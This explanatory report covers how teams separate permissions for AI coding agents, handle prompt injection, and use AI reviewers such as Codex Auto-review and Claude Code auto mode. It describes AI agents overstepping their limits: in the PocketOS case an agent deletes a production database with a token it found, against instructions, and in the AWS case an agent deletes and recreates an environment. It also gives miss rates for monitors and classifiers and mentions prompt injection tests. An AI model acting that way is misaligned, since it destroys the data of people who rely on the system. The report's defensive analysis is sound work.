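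### Who can do what at the shop

Reading code, writing it, merging it and deploying it are separate permissions. In OpenAI's example, an agent that fixes a bug may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but can't merge the fix or deploy it. The shop could divide its permissions like this:

| Who | Read code | Push code | Merge into main | Deploy to staging | Deploy to production | Change customer data |
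|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Eight writing agents | Yes | Own branch only | No | No | No | No |
| Testing agent | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Release agent | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Release service | No | No | No | No | After approval | After approval |
| Engineers | Yes | Yes | After colleagues approve | Yes | Through the service | Through the service |

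Only the release service holds the production credential. The eleven agents hold 19 of 66 possible permissions (eleven agents times six columns).

The writing and testing agents need realistic data but not real customers' data, so the shop can give them a database of invented customers. This database can be on a separate server, with a password that doesn't work in production. The separation also avoids the problem in the Replit case, where development and live data shared a database.

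Deleting backups should require a separate account. If the credential that can delete the live database can also delete its backups, one mistake can destroy both. The release service could be allowed to create backups but not delete them. The separate account, which no agent could use, would delete old ones.

### What the agents can do together

A table of individual permissions can hide what a group can do. If agents can ask each other for help, the group has every permission that any member has. Write P₁ for the first agent's set of permissions, P₂ for the second's, and so on. The group's permissions are the union of these sets:

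*Group permissions = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P₁₁*

The agents can bring about an outcome without a person if their combined permissions include every permission it requires. In the shop, the eleven agents' combined permissions cover reading code, pushing it and deploying to staging. Even working together, they can't merge, deploy to production or change customer data.

Now suppose the shop saves time by giving all eleven agents one administrator's credential that has all six permissions and is exempt from the approval rules.

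| Outcome | Permissions required | Agents needed, separate identities | Agents needed, shared credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed code runs on staging | Push, deploy to staging | Two | One |
| Unreviewed code runs in production | Push, merge, deploy to production | Impossible without a person | One |
| A script overwrites customers' addresses | Change customer data | Impossible without a person | One |

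Even a weaker shared credential would leave no separation among the agents, because it must include every permission that any of them needs. Each of the eleven agents could then do anything the group can do, even if the shop calls it a planner, a tester or a release agent.

Sharing permission also makes an accident more likely. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per month of trying to delete something important in production. If all eleven have permission to do so, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10% a month, compared with 1% if only one agent has permission.

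The first row of the table shows that even with separate identities, a writing agent and the release agent can together put unreviewed code on staging. That is acceptable if staging contains only fake customer data and no production passwords, but not if somebody has copied the live database there. OpenAI recommends testing permissions in combination for this reason.

The calculation must also include permissions that agents can obtain indirectly, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether O'Hara could ever reach a file. The shop's testing agent starts jobs that run the writing agents' code. If those jobs carried a production credential, a writing agent's code could use it, even though neither agent has that permission in the table. Test jobs should therefore get credentials that can only read the repository.

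### Agents that start other agents

If an agent could give its sub-agents permissions that it doesn't have, none of these limits would hold. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon for running agents that prevents this. When an agent starts another, the system checks that the new agent's permissions don't exceed its parent's, and no agent can grant permissions to itself. The parent also lends the new agent part of its own budget, so starting more agents doesn't increase the total money available.

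Under this rule, each new agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, so starting sub-agents doesn't add to the agents' combined permissions. If each of the shop's eleven agents started four sub-agents, the resulting 55 agents could do only what the original eleven could. But more agents could make mistakes, so a sub-agent should usually get fewer permissions than its parent. For example, a sub-agent that searches the code for old address formats needs to read the repository but not to push to it.

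Eisenach and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs of these properties for the code that performs the checks. The main permission guarantee applies only when an agent starts. A later change to its permissions is bounded by whoever issues the change, but not by every agent further up the chain. The proofs also don't establish whether the first agent's permissions were sensible.

### Agents that read text from strangers

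The shop's planning agent reads customers' bug reports, which anyone can write. A report might contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the engineer. This is called prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as an unsolved weakness in all large language models. An agent that reads such text shouldn't also hold powerful credentials, because the text's author might influence how the agent uses them.

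Meta's rule is that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task requires all three, Meta says the agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

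The planning agent can read strangers' text and the shop's private code, so it must not be able to change anything or send messages outside the company. It can only propose a plan to the engineer. In Meta's own example, a coding agent can reach some production systems and change them, so Meta would instead filter what the agent reads according to who wrote it. People would review cases where the filter wrongly blocked something.

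An agent can also switch between allowed combinations during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the internet but not to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

Teams that use several agents have to apply the rule to every agent that text reaches. If the planning agent copies a customer's bug report into its plan, the writing agents that receive the plan are reading a stranger's text too. The engineer's approval of the plan helps only if the engineer notices the suspicious passage. Stronger protection comes from letting the writing agents change only their own branches, in sandboxes that can't contact the outside world.

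Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege because the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. For example, an agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong database.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

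Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

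The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which employees linked to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon and the newspaper agree that AI tools were involved in the December incident, though Amazon called their involvement a coincidence. Both also describe permissions that were too broad. If the newspaper's description is right, the decisive permission allowed the agent to delete a production environment without a second person's agreement. An agent without that permission could have proposed the deletion but not carried it out.

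Correcting the engineer's role would have been enough only if the engineer didn't need permission to delete environments. Some engineers do need it, and an agent that inherits their permissions can then delete environments too. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids this. Amazon may well be right that a person could have made the same mistake, but that is also a good reason to require two people for such a change, as Amazon's new peer-review rule may now do.

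### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was doing a routine task in staging. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

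The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

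The project's instructions had prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but what an agent says afterward isn't reliable evidence of why it acted.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token was far too powerful and that the deletion ran immediately. Railway says it has since recovered all the data. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

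Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane says every Railway token has full permissions. Railway says it already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that its token creation process didn't make these options obvious and that the easiest one gave too much access.

The token was for managing domains and never needed permission to delete a volume. Railway's narrower tokens might not have removed that permission, because as Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works and not which operations it allows. A token limited to the production site might therefore still have been able to delete production data. Railway offers finer permissions for outside apps that a user connects to an account. Removing the delete permission or keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it would have prevented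 this deletion.

Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard. This gives a person time to undo a mistake, though it doesn't separate any permissions. Railway also recommends a newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach.

Crane and Railway both describe an agent that had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but neither mentions untrusted input. If there was none, the agent would have satisfied Meta's rule and still deleted the database.

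### What separation costs

Someone has to decide what each agent may do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task requires them. A developer can write a policy for conventional software because its purpose is known, but an agent's purpose changes with each request, and the person making the request may know nothing about security.

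The shop can reduce this work by setting permissions for roles instead of individual agents. Its eleven agents have four roles, so the six columns of the table require 24 decisions instead of 66. Adding a ninth writing agent would require no new decisions. But the engineers still have to create the identities, set up the release service and test that each refusal works.

Agents also stall when they lack a permission or when nobody answers a request. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that an agent can wait indefinitely if an approval process has no time limit or fallback. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. For a production release, the safe default is to deny the request, and the agent can work on something else in the meantime.

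The system Jing tested, which separates planning, approval, execution and auditing, wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, if the shop's agents made 110 harmless requests a day, about 12 would be refused, and the engineer would spend two hours sorting them out at ten minutes each. Jing's test included only 54 normal operations, so the rate for a real team could be quite different.

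Two hours a day is a strong incentive to give every agent broader access. OpenAI warns that controls can push people towards tools with less oversight if they make legitimate work difficult. An engineer who has dealt with ten refusals might paste a personal password into the agent's settings, and the table would then no longer match the agent's actual permissions.

A team can relieve this pressure by making exceptions easy to get but temporary. OpenAI prefers time-limited permissions to permanent ones, and wants each refusal to show which limit the agent reached and what would justify an exception. NIST's catalogue includes regular reviews that remove permissions people no longer need. If the release agent needs to read production logs to investigate a fault, the engineer could grant access for an hour. Without a time limit, the permission would probably stay until somebody happened to notice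 it.

Some restrictions also interrupt agents' work much more than others. Limiting which files each writing agent can read may cause frequent stalls, because it's hard to predict which files a task will need. Removing production passwords from every place agents can read, and moving backups to a separate account, should cause very few stalls, since agents don't need those passwords or backups to write or test code. A small team could reasonably start with those two changes.

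## Can another AI do the approving?

An agent will sometimes need to do something outside its sandbox, however carefully a team sets permissions. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to have to either approve each such action themselves or switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second AI agent decides whether to approve these actions.

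### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In the usual setup, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands without review, but it can't use the network. It has to ask before it runs a command outside the sandbox, edits files elsewhere, contacts a blocked address or uses certain outside tools. OpenAI says these requests go to the user by default, or to the reviewing agent if the user turns on Auto-review. Requests to control desktop apps always go to the user.

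The reviewing agent receives the exact action and a condensed transcript of the user's messages, the coding agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It doesn't receive the coding agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI designed it to deny actions that would send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, weaken security in a broad or lasting way, or risk serious irreversible damage, so it would have at least one reason to refuse a deletion like the one at PocketOS. But it may approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it.

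After a denial, the coding agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewing agent also checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

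### Three interruptions in 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

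All 720 requests would have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but only three did with Auto-review, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI puts the reduction at roughly 200-fold, though it depends on the work and the sandbox settings. At these rates, the shop's eleven busy agents would make about 396 requests in a day of 5,500 actions. The engineer would need almost ten hours to answer them all at a minute and a half each, but would have only one or two to answer with Auto-review.

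The reviewing agent denied about one action in 1,400. Like Anthropic's block rate of one in 47,000, this doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through. To estimate that, OpenAI tested the reviewer on known dangerous actions, many of them artificial because real traffic contains so few.

| Test | Correctly denied | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
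| Prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), which checks whether the reviewer would deny any action in a sequence | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The prompt injection score drops to 90.2% when OpenAI adds categories such as destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but SaaStr and PocketOS both lost data to deletions, so a team with a live database should test such cases itself.

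The snapshot and the first test give a very rough estimate of how many dangerous requests get through. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous requests, there were about 7.75 dangerous requests in the 10,000 actions, and the reviewer approved about 0.75 of them. For the shop, that would mean approving about two a week. The real number could be much lower, because some of the seven denials were probably mistakes. Artificial tests may also be easier or harder than real requests.

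Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and that OpenAI's own testers misled it. They also don't regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sends more of the agent's work to review. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip this review, though the user can check the edits in the version history. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents, go to a classifier.

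The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased toward blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real overeager actions.

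That set had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

OpenAI and Anthropic give their reviewers different information. Anthropic withholds the coding agent's explanations from its reviewer, a classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of earlier actions, which might contain instructions from a stranger. Including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without it, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

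After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as running recognised commands to delete critical folders or using outside tools that the organisation has set to require a prompt.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro got a similar feature in November 2026. Giri and Raina (2026) explain in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that a model reviews actions the user's rules don't cover. It approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user about uncertain cases. Kiro currently uses an Anthropic model for this, so the same AI may review the actions of competing companies' coding agents.

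### AI approval for pull requests

In September 2026, GitHub added an option to count Copilot's approvals of pull requests. Each Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change looks ready to merge, and administrators can let Copilot turn that assessment into an approval (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). They can also limit its approvals to certain files, such as documentation but not payment code. A new commit cancels the approval.

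In late August, GitHub extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests opened by its own coding agent. If a repository requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, Copilot could presumably both write a change and provide the only approval. A person would still have to merge it, because the coding agent can't.

Anthropic changed its position on AI approval within a year. When it launched its Code Review tool in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving pull requests was "still a human call". *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents that Anthropic released that November. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward fixes failing tests and responds to comments, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, notes that it doesn't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals works out who still has to approve a change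 and can approve it itself if the team's policy allows.

The team writes the policy as a file in the repository. Each rule specifies which files it covers, whether Claude may approve changes to them, and how many "seats" people must fill. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, changes to billing code need two people, while changes to test data need one person once Code Review has passed. A rule can depend on facts, such as how many lines changed, or on a classifier's estimate of how risky the change is.

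Such a policy may guarantee less human review than a team expects. The author can fill a seat, so if there is only one, nobody else has to look at the change. If there are no seats, a change written by a bot can merge without anybody having seen it. Letting Claude approve a change doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has reviewed. Claude Approvals can't block a merge until the team makes it a required check on GitHub.

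Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, objects to one of Anthropic's starter policies, which requires a single seat once Code Review passes. A person must always approve changes to the approval policy itself, but Anthropic doesn't give the same protection to many of the files that contain agents' instructions. Mawer proposes that classifiers be allowed to add human reviewers but never remove them, since wrongly adding the security team takes a little of its time, while wrongly removing a reviewer may let a harmful change merge.

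| Tool | What the AI may approve | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Most actions that would otherwise wait for the user | Control of desktop apps, and work that stalls after denials |
| Claude Code auto mode | Most commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Certain deletions and tools, and work that stalls after repeated blocks |
| Kiro's "Approve for me" | Routine actions that the user's rules don't cover | Actions the reviewing model is unsure about |
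| Copilot code review | Pull requests, within limits administrators set | Files the administrators exclude |
| Claude Approvals | Pull requests that the team's policy allows | Changes to the policy, and anything else it reserves for people |

### The alternative is often no review

The case for AI approval depends on what it replaces. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents automated review as a practical check on code that people can't oversee thoroughly.

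People also turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with every tool trusted. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, a permission that covers almost anything a program can do. An AI approver gives these people a check they otherwise wouldn't have.

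Auto mode may also do better than people who do answer the prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Approval fatigue probably played a part, because the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

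The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But even an engineer who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would miss more than half of them.

None of this makes an AI approver as good as a person who reads carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

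### What AI reviewers catch in code

The figures for code review are less direct. After Anthropic introduced Code Review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026). This suggests that its comments are usually right, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses.

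The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached production. These bugs had all got past whatever checks were in place, so they were probably harder to spot than most. If the shop had twelve such incidents a year, it could hope to avoid four. The estimate covers missed bugs, but not how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

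*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which Claude reviews every pull request and a classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, although changes to some files always need a person's approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

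This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from AI review, because the team has automated tests, gradual releases and fast rollbacks, and the models presumably improved over the summer.

Automated review can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

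### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults, which is close to Auto-review's result for overeager actions. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

But if both are copies of the same model, there may be faults that neither can recognise. Let b be the share of faults in this shared blind spot, and q the chance that a reviewer misses any other fault. If the remaining misses are independent, then for k reviewers:

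*Share missed by all = b + (1 − b) × qᵏ*

In the table below, each reviewer alone misses 100 of 1,000 faults. The columns differ only in how many of those 100 are in the shared blind spot.

| Reviewers | None shared | 20 shared | 50 shared | All 100 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

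If half of the misses are shared, a second reviewer reduces them from 100 to 53, instead of to 10 as it would if the misses were independent. Adding more copies after that barely helps, because they all miss the same 50. A team that assumed independence would expect five reviewers to miss about one fault in 100,000, but they would miss one in 20.

The study with 1,053 testers offers a real example, although it compares people with an AI. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16. They caught only six, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer would surely have caught more of the 116 than these testers did, but perhaps fewer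 than the engineer's overall catch rate would suggest.

Some evidence suggests that copies of a model repeat each other's mistakes. In benchmarks that the developer paddo published in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one code change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. The developer's logs also contain 51 reviews by another company's model of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug.

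These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs were added between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. The logs don't show how many of the bugs a second Claude review would have found. The numbers are a good reason to try a reviewer from another company, but they don't measure how much it helps.

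Using different models won't remove every blind spot. If nobody has written down which address format the courier's system reads, five models from five companies could all approve the shop's address script.

### Two agents, one operator

Separation of duties also requires independent parties, and two agents are not independent if one engineer controls both. That engineer can choose both models, write both sets of instructions and decide which findings to ignore. In Codex, individual users can customise the reviewing agent's policy, although a company's managed settings take precedence. A company that wants Auto-review to restrain agents regardless of users' preferences should set the policy centrally. According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as human approval.

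Companies also need reason to trust the monitoring itself. A staff member at METR (2026) spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Only some had been fixed when METR published its account. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, which would make such tests more important.

Before giving an AI authority to approve changes, a team can compare its decisions with those of the current reviewers. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends starting in observe mode, where Claude posts its decisions without approving anything, and enforcing the policy once those decisions match the reviewers'. But if the reviewers approve 97% of changes, an AI that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time.

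Planted faults are a better test. Suppose the shop inserts 200 faults into copies of old changes and its first AI reviewer misses 20. If a second reviewer catches 18 of those 20, it is well worth paying for. If it catches only two, the shop would do better to look for a different kind of check, even if the second reviewer catches 90% of all 200 faults. The Claude Code team does something similar with real faults. It turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to its AI reviewer that doesn't improve the reviewer's score.

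## Which actions should wait for a person?

Agents that need a person's approval for every action spend most of the day waiting, but if no action needs approval, the shop may find out about a faulty address script from its customers. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) describes the same problem at banks, where reviewing everything uses up the time that agents save, and code for credit decisions can reach production without evidence that anyone oversaw it if nothing is reviewed.

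### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, q the chance that a reviewer catches it, and r the cost of the review, including any delay. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, some harmful actions still get through, and the expected cost is p × L × (1 − q) + r. Review is therefore cheaper when:

*p × L × q > r*

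The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold for checking a draft is the same rule, solved for the smallest p that justifies a check. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to choose between several kinds of check, such as automatic verification, a sandbox or a person's approval.

Here is the rule for three actions at the shop, with invented figures. Losses and costs are in minutes of staff time.

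| Action | p | L | q | p × L × q | r | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | 2% | 30 | 80% | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| Change to login code | 2% | 6,000 | 60% | 72 | 30 | Yes |
| Database deletion | 1% | 60,000 | 90% | 540 | 10 | Yes |

Now suppose the reviewer is tired and catches only a third as many harmful actions. The refusal rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's study fell by roughly that much over a session. Reviewing the deletion still prevents an average loss of 180 minutes, far more than the ten minutes it takes. Reviewing the login change is no longer worthwhile, because it takes 30 minutes and now prevents an average loss of only 24.

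This doesn't make the login change any safer. The expected loss is 120 minutes without review, 126 with a tired reviewer and 78 with a fresh one. The shop should hold the change until the next morning, when the engineer is fresh, unless the delay would add more than 42 minutes to the expected loss.

Nobody knows p or L precisely, but for some actions rough estimates are enough. Reviewing database deletions is worthwhile even if only one in 5,400 is harmful. The login change is a closer call, because if p were 0.8% instead of 2%, review would cost slightly more than it saves. The rule also considers only average outcomes, so a business that couldn't survive losing its database should not let agents delete it at all.

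If all actions were alike, the shop would review either all of them or none under the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an exception, which arises when errors spread through later unreviewed actions. In its example, the expected harm from one unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of a review, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That share depends on how quickly errors spread, and the example assumes that rate.

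In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which actions get the strongest checks, with the same computing budget for each. When the actions most likely to fail got the strongest checks, 14.8% of tasks still included a seriously harmful action. Ranking actions by p × L instead reduced this to 5.8%. The researchers' own method, which also weighs the resources each check uses, left 7.0% but sent fewer actions to a person (8.7% instead of 12.6%). However, the simulation assumes that human approval prevents 96% of failures. The testers in Anthropic's study refused a far smaller share of dangerous commands, so approval could prevent far fewer failures in practice.

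### Published ways to sort actions

Few teams could estimate four numbers for every action, so most published schemes sort actions into a few groups. AWS recommends three: agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify an operator when they take medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS advises enforcing these tiers at a gateway that requests must pass through before the agent can act, with an automated filter that removes clear violations before they reach a person. AWS reports no tests of the scheme.

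*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions only by what people can restore afterwards. An agent may act freely if the action has no outside effect. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify someone. If it can only compensate for the effect at a known cost, it must ask or stay within an agreed budget. If recovery would be hard, it must ask every time, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own authority. Publishing private data counts as irreversible because people who have read the message will still know what it said after it is deleted.

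The same piece of work can move between groups as it goes through the pipeline. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes and rates opening a pull request as reversible but merging code as only semi-reversible.

Kang's scheme for regulated companies sorts coding tasks by whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can reverse a deployment without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is. For a change to credit approval, a person approves the approach before the agent writes code, and later approves the deployment. For most other customer-facing changes, a person approves only the deployment. Internal tools deploy automatically, with monitoring.

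The system is supposed to apply the strictest tier when it is unsure how to classify a task. But Kang's procedure assigns customer-facing changes to the middle tier before it checks for uncertainty, so if the system can't tell whether such a change affects credit approval, nobody has to approve the approach. Checking for uncertainty first would fix this.

Kang estimates that the scheme keeps 84–97% of the speed of ungoverned agents. The estimate is based on assumptions about the mix of tasks and the speed of each tier, not data from a company that has used the scheme. A type of task can move to a lighter tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, among other conditions. Such a run is fairly weak evidence, since changes that fail 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of producing one.

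*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its supervision to each developer. Before building it, the researchers surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their understanding of the code. But respondents didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

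Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, the action goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a note for later inspection, or waits for the developer. Each decision adjusts future scores. Developers can also set strict limits, such as a folder the agent must never edit. Hedwig's software enforces these limits separately from the AI model.

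Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 operations, using invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. An AI judge rated four of the operations as ones the cautious developer would want to review. Hedwig stopped for all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the developer's preferences in an instruction file, stopped for only two of the four. The judge predicted that the permissive developer would want no check-ins, but Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never did. The test shows that Hedwig can adapt, but a single run with no real users is not enough to show that it chooses well.

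Learning from approvals could also make approval fatigue worse. In the test, Shukla and colleagues had Hedwig relax some checks for developers who approved at least 90% of requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, so a typical user might qualify for the relaxed checks without reading carefully. Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes, which may help, but it doesn't yet factor in whether a change is reversible.

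*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) proposes basing an agent's autonomy on evidence about its work instead of people's approvals. At level 0 the agent only suggests code, and at level 1 a person approves its edits. At level 2 it can finish a task without step-by-step approval, and a person reviews only work that lacks proof or has failed a check. At level 3 agents build on one another's work and a person audits samples. At level 4 agents merge and deploy within a set policy. An agent earns its level separately for each type of task and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

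The levels are untested, but Khan and Kumar measured one kind of evidence in 45 sessions by a single developer. They estimate that in about 23% of the stretches of work where an agent edited code, no independent check followed the last edit. Only 42% of the to-do items that agents marked as complete after editing had such a check, and they propose 95% for level 3. Even reaching 95% might not mean much yet, because their prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed.

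| Scheme | What it uses to sort | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Impact and reversibility | None reported |
| Waghmare and Sufi | What people can restore | Recorded agent runs and small recovery experiments |
| Kang | Regulation, effect on customers, reversibility, data | Calculations from assumed figures |
| Hedwig | Features of the change and the developer's past decisions | 11 operations with invented histories |
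| Soei | Proof of the agent's earlier work | 45 sessions from one developer; levels untested |

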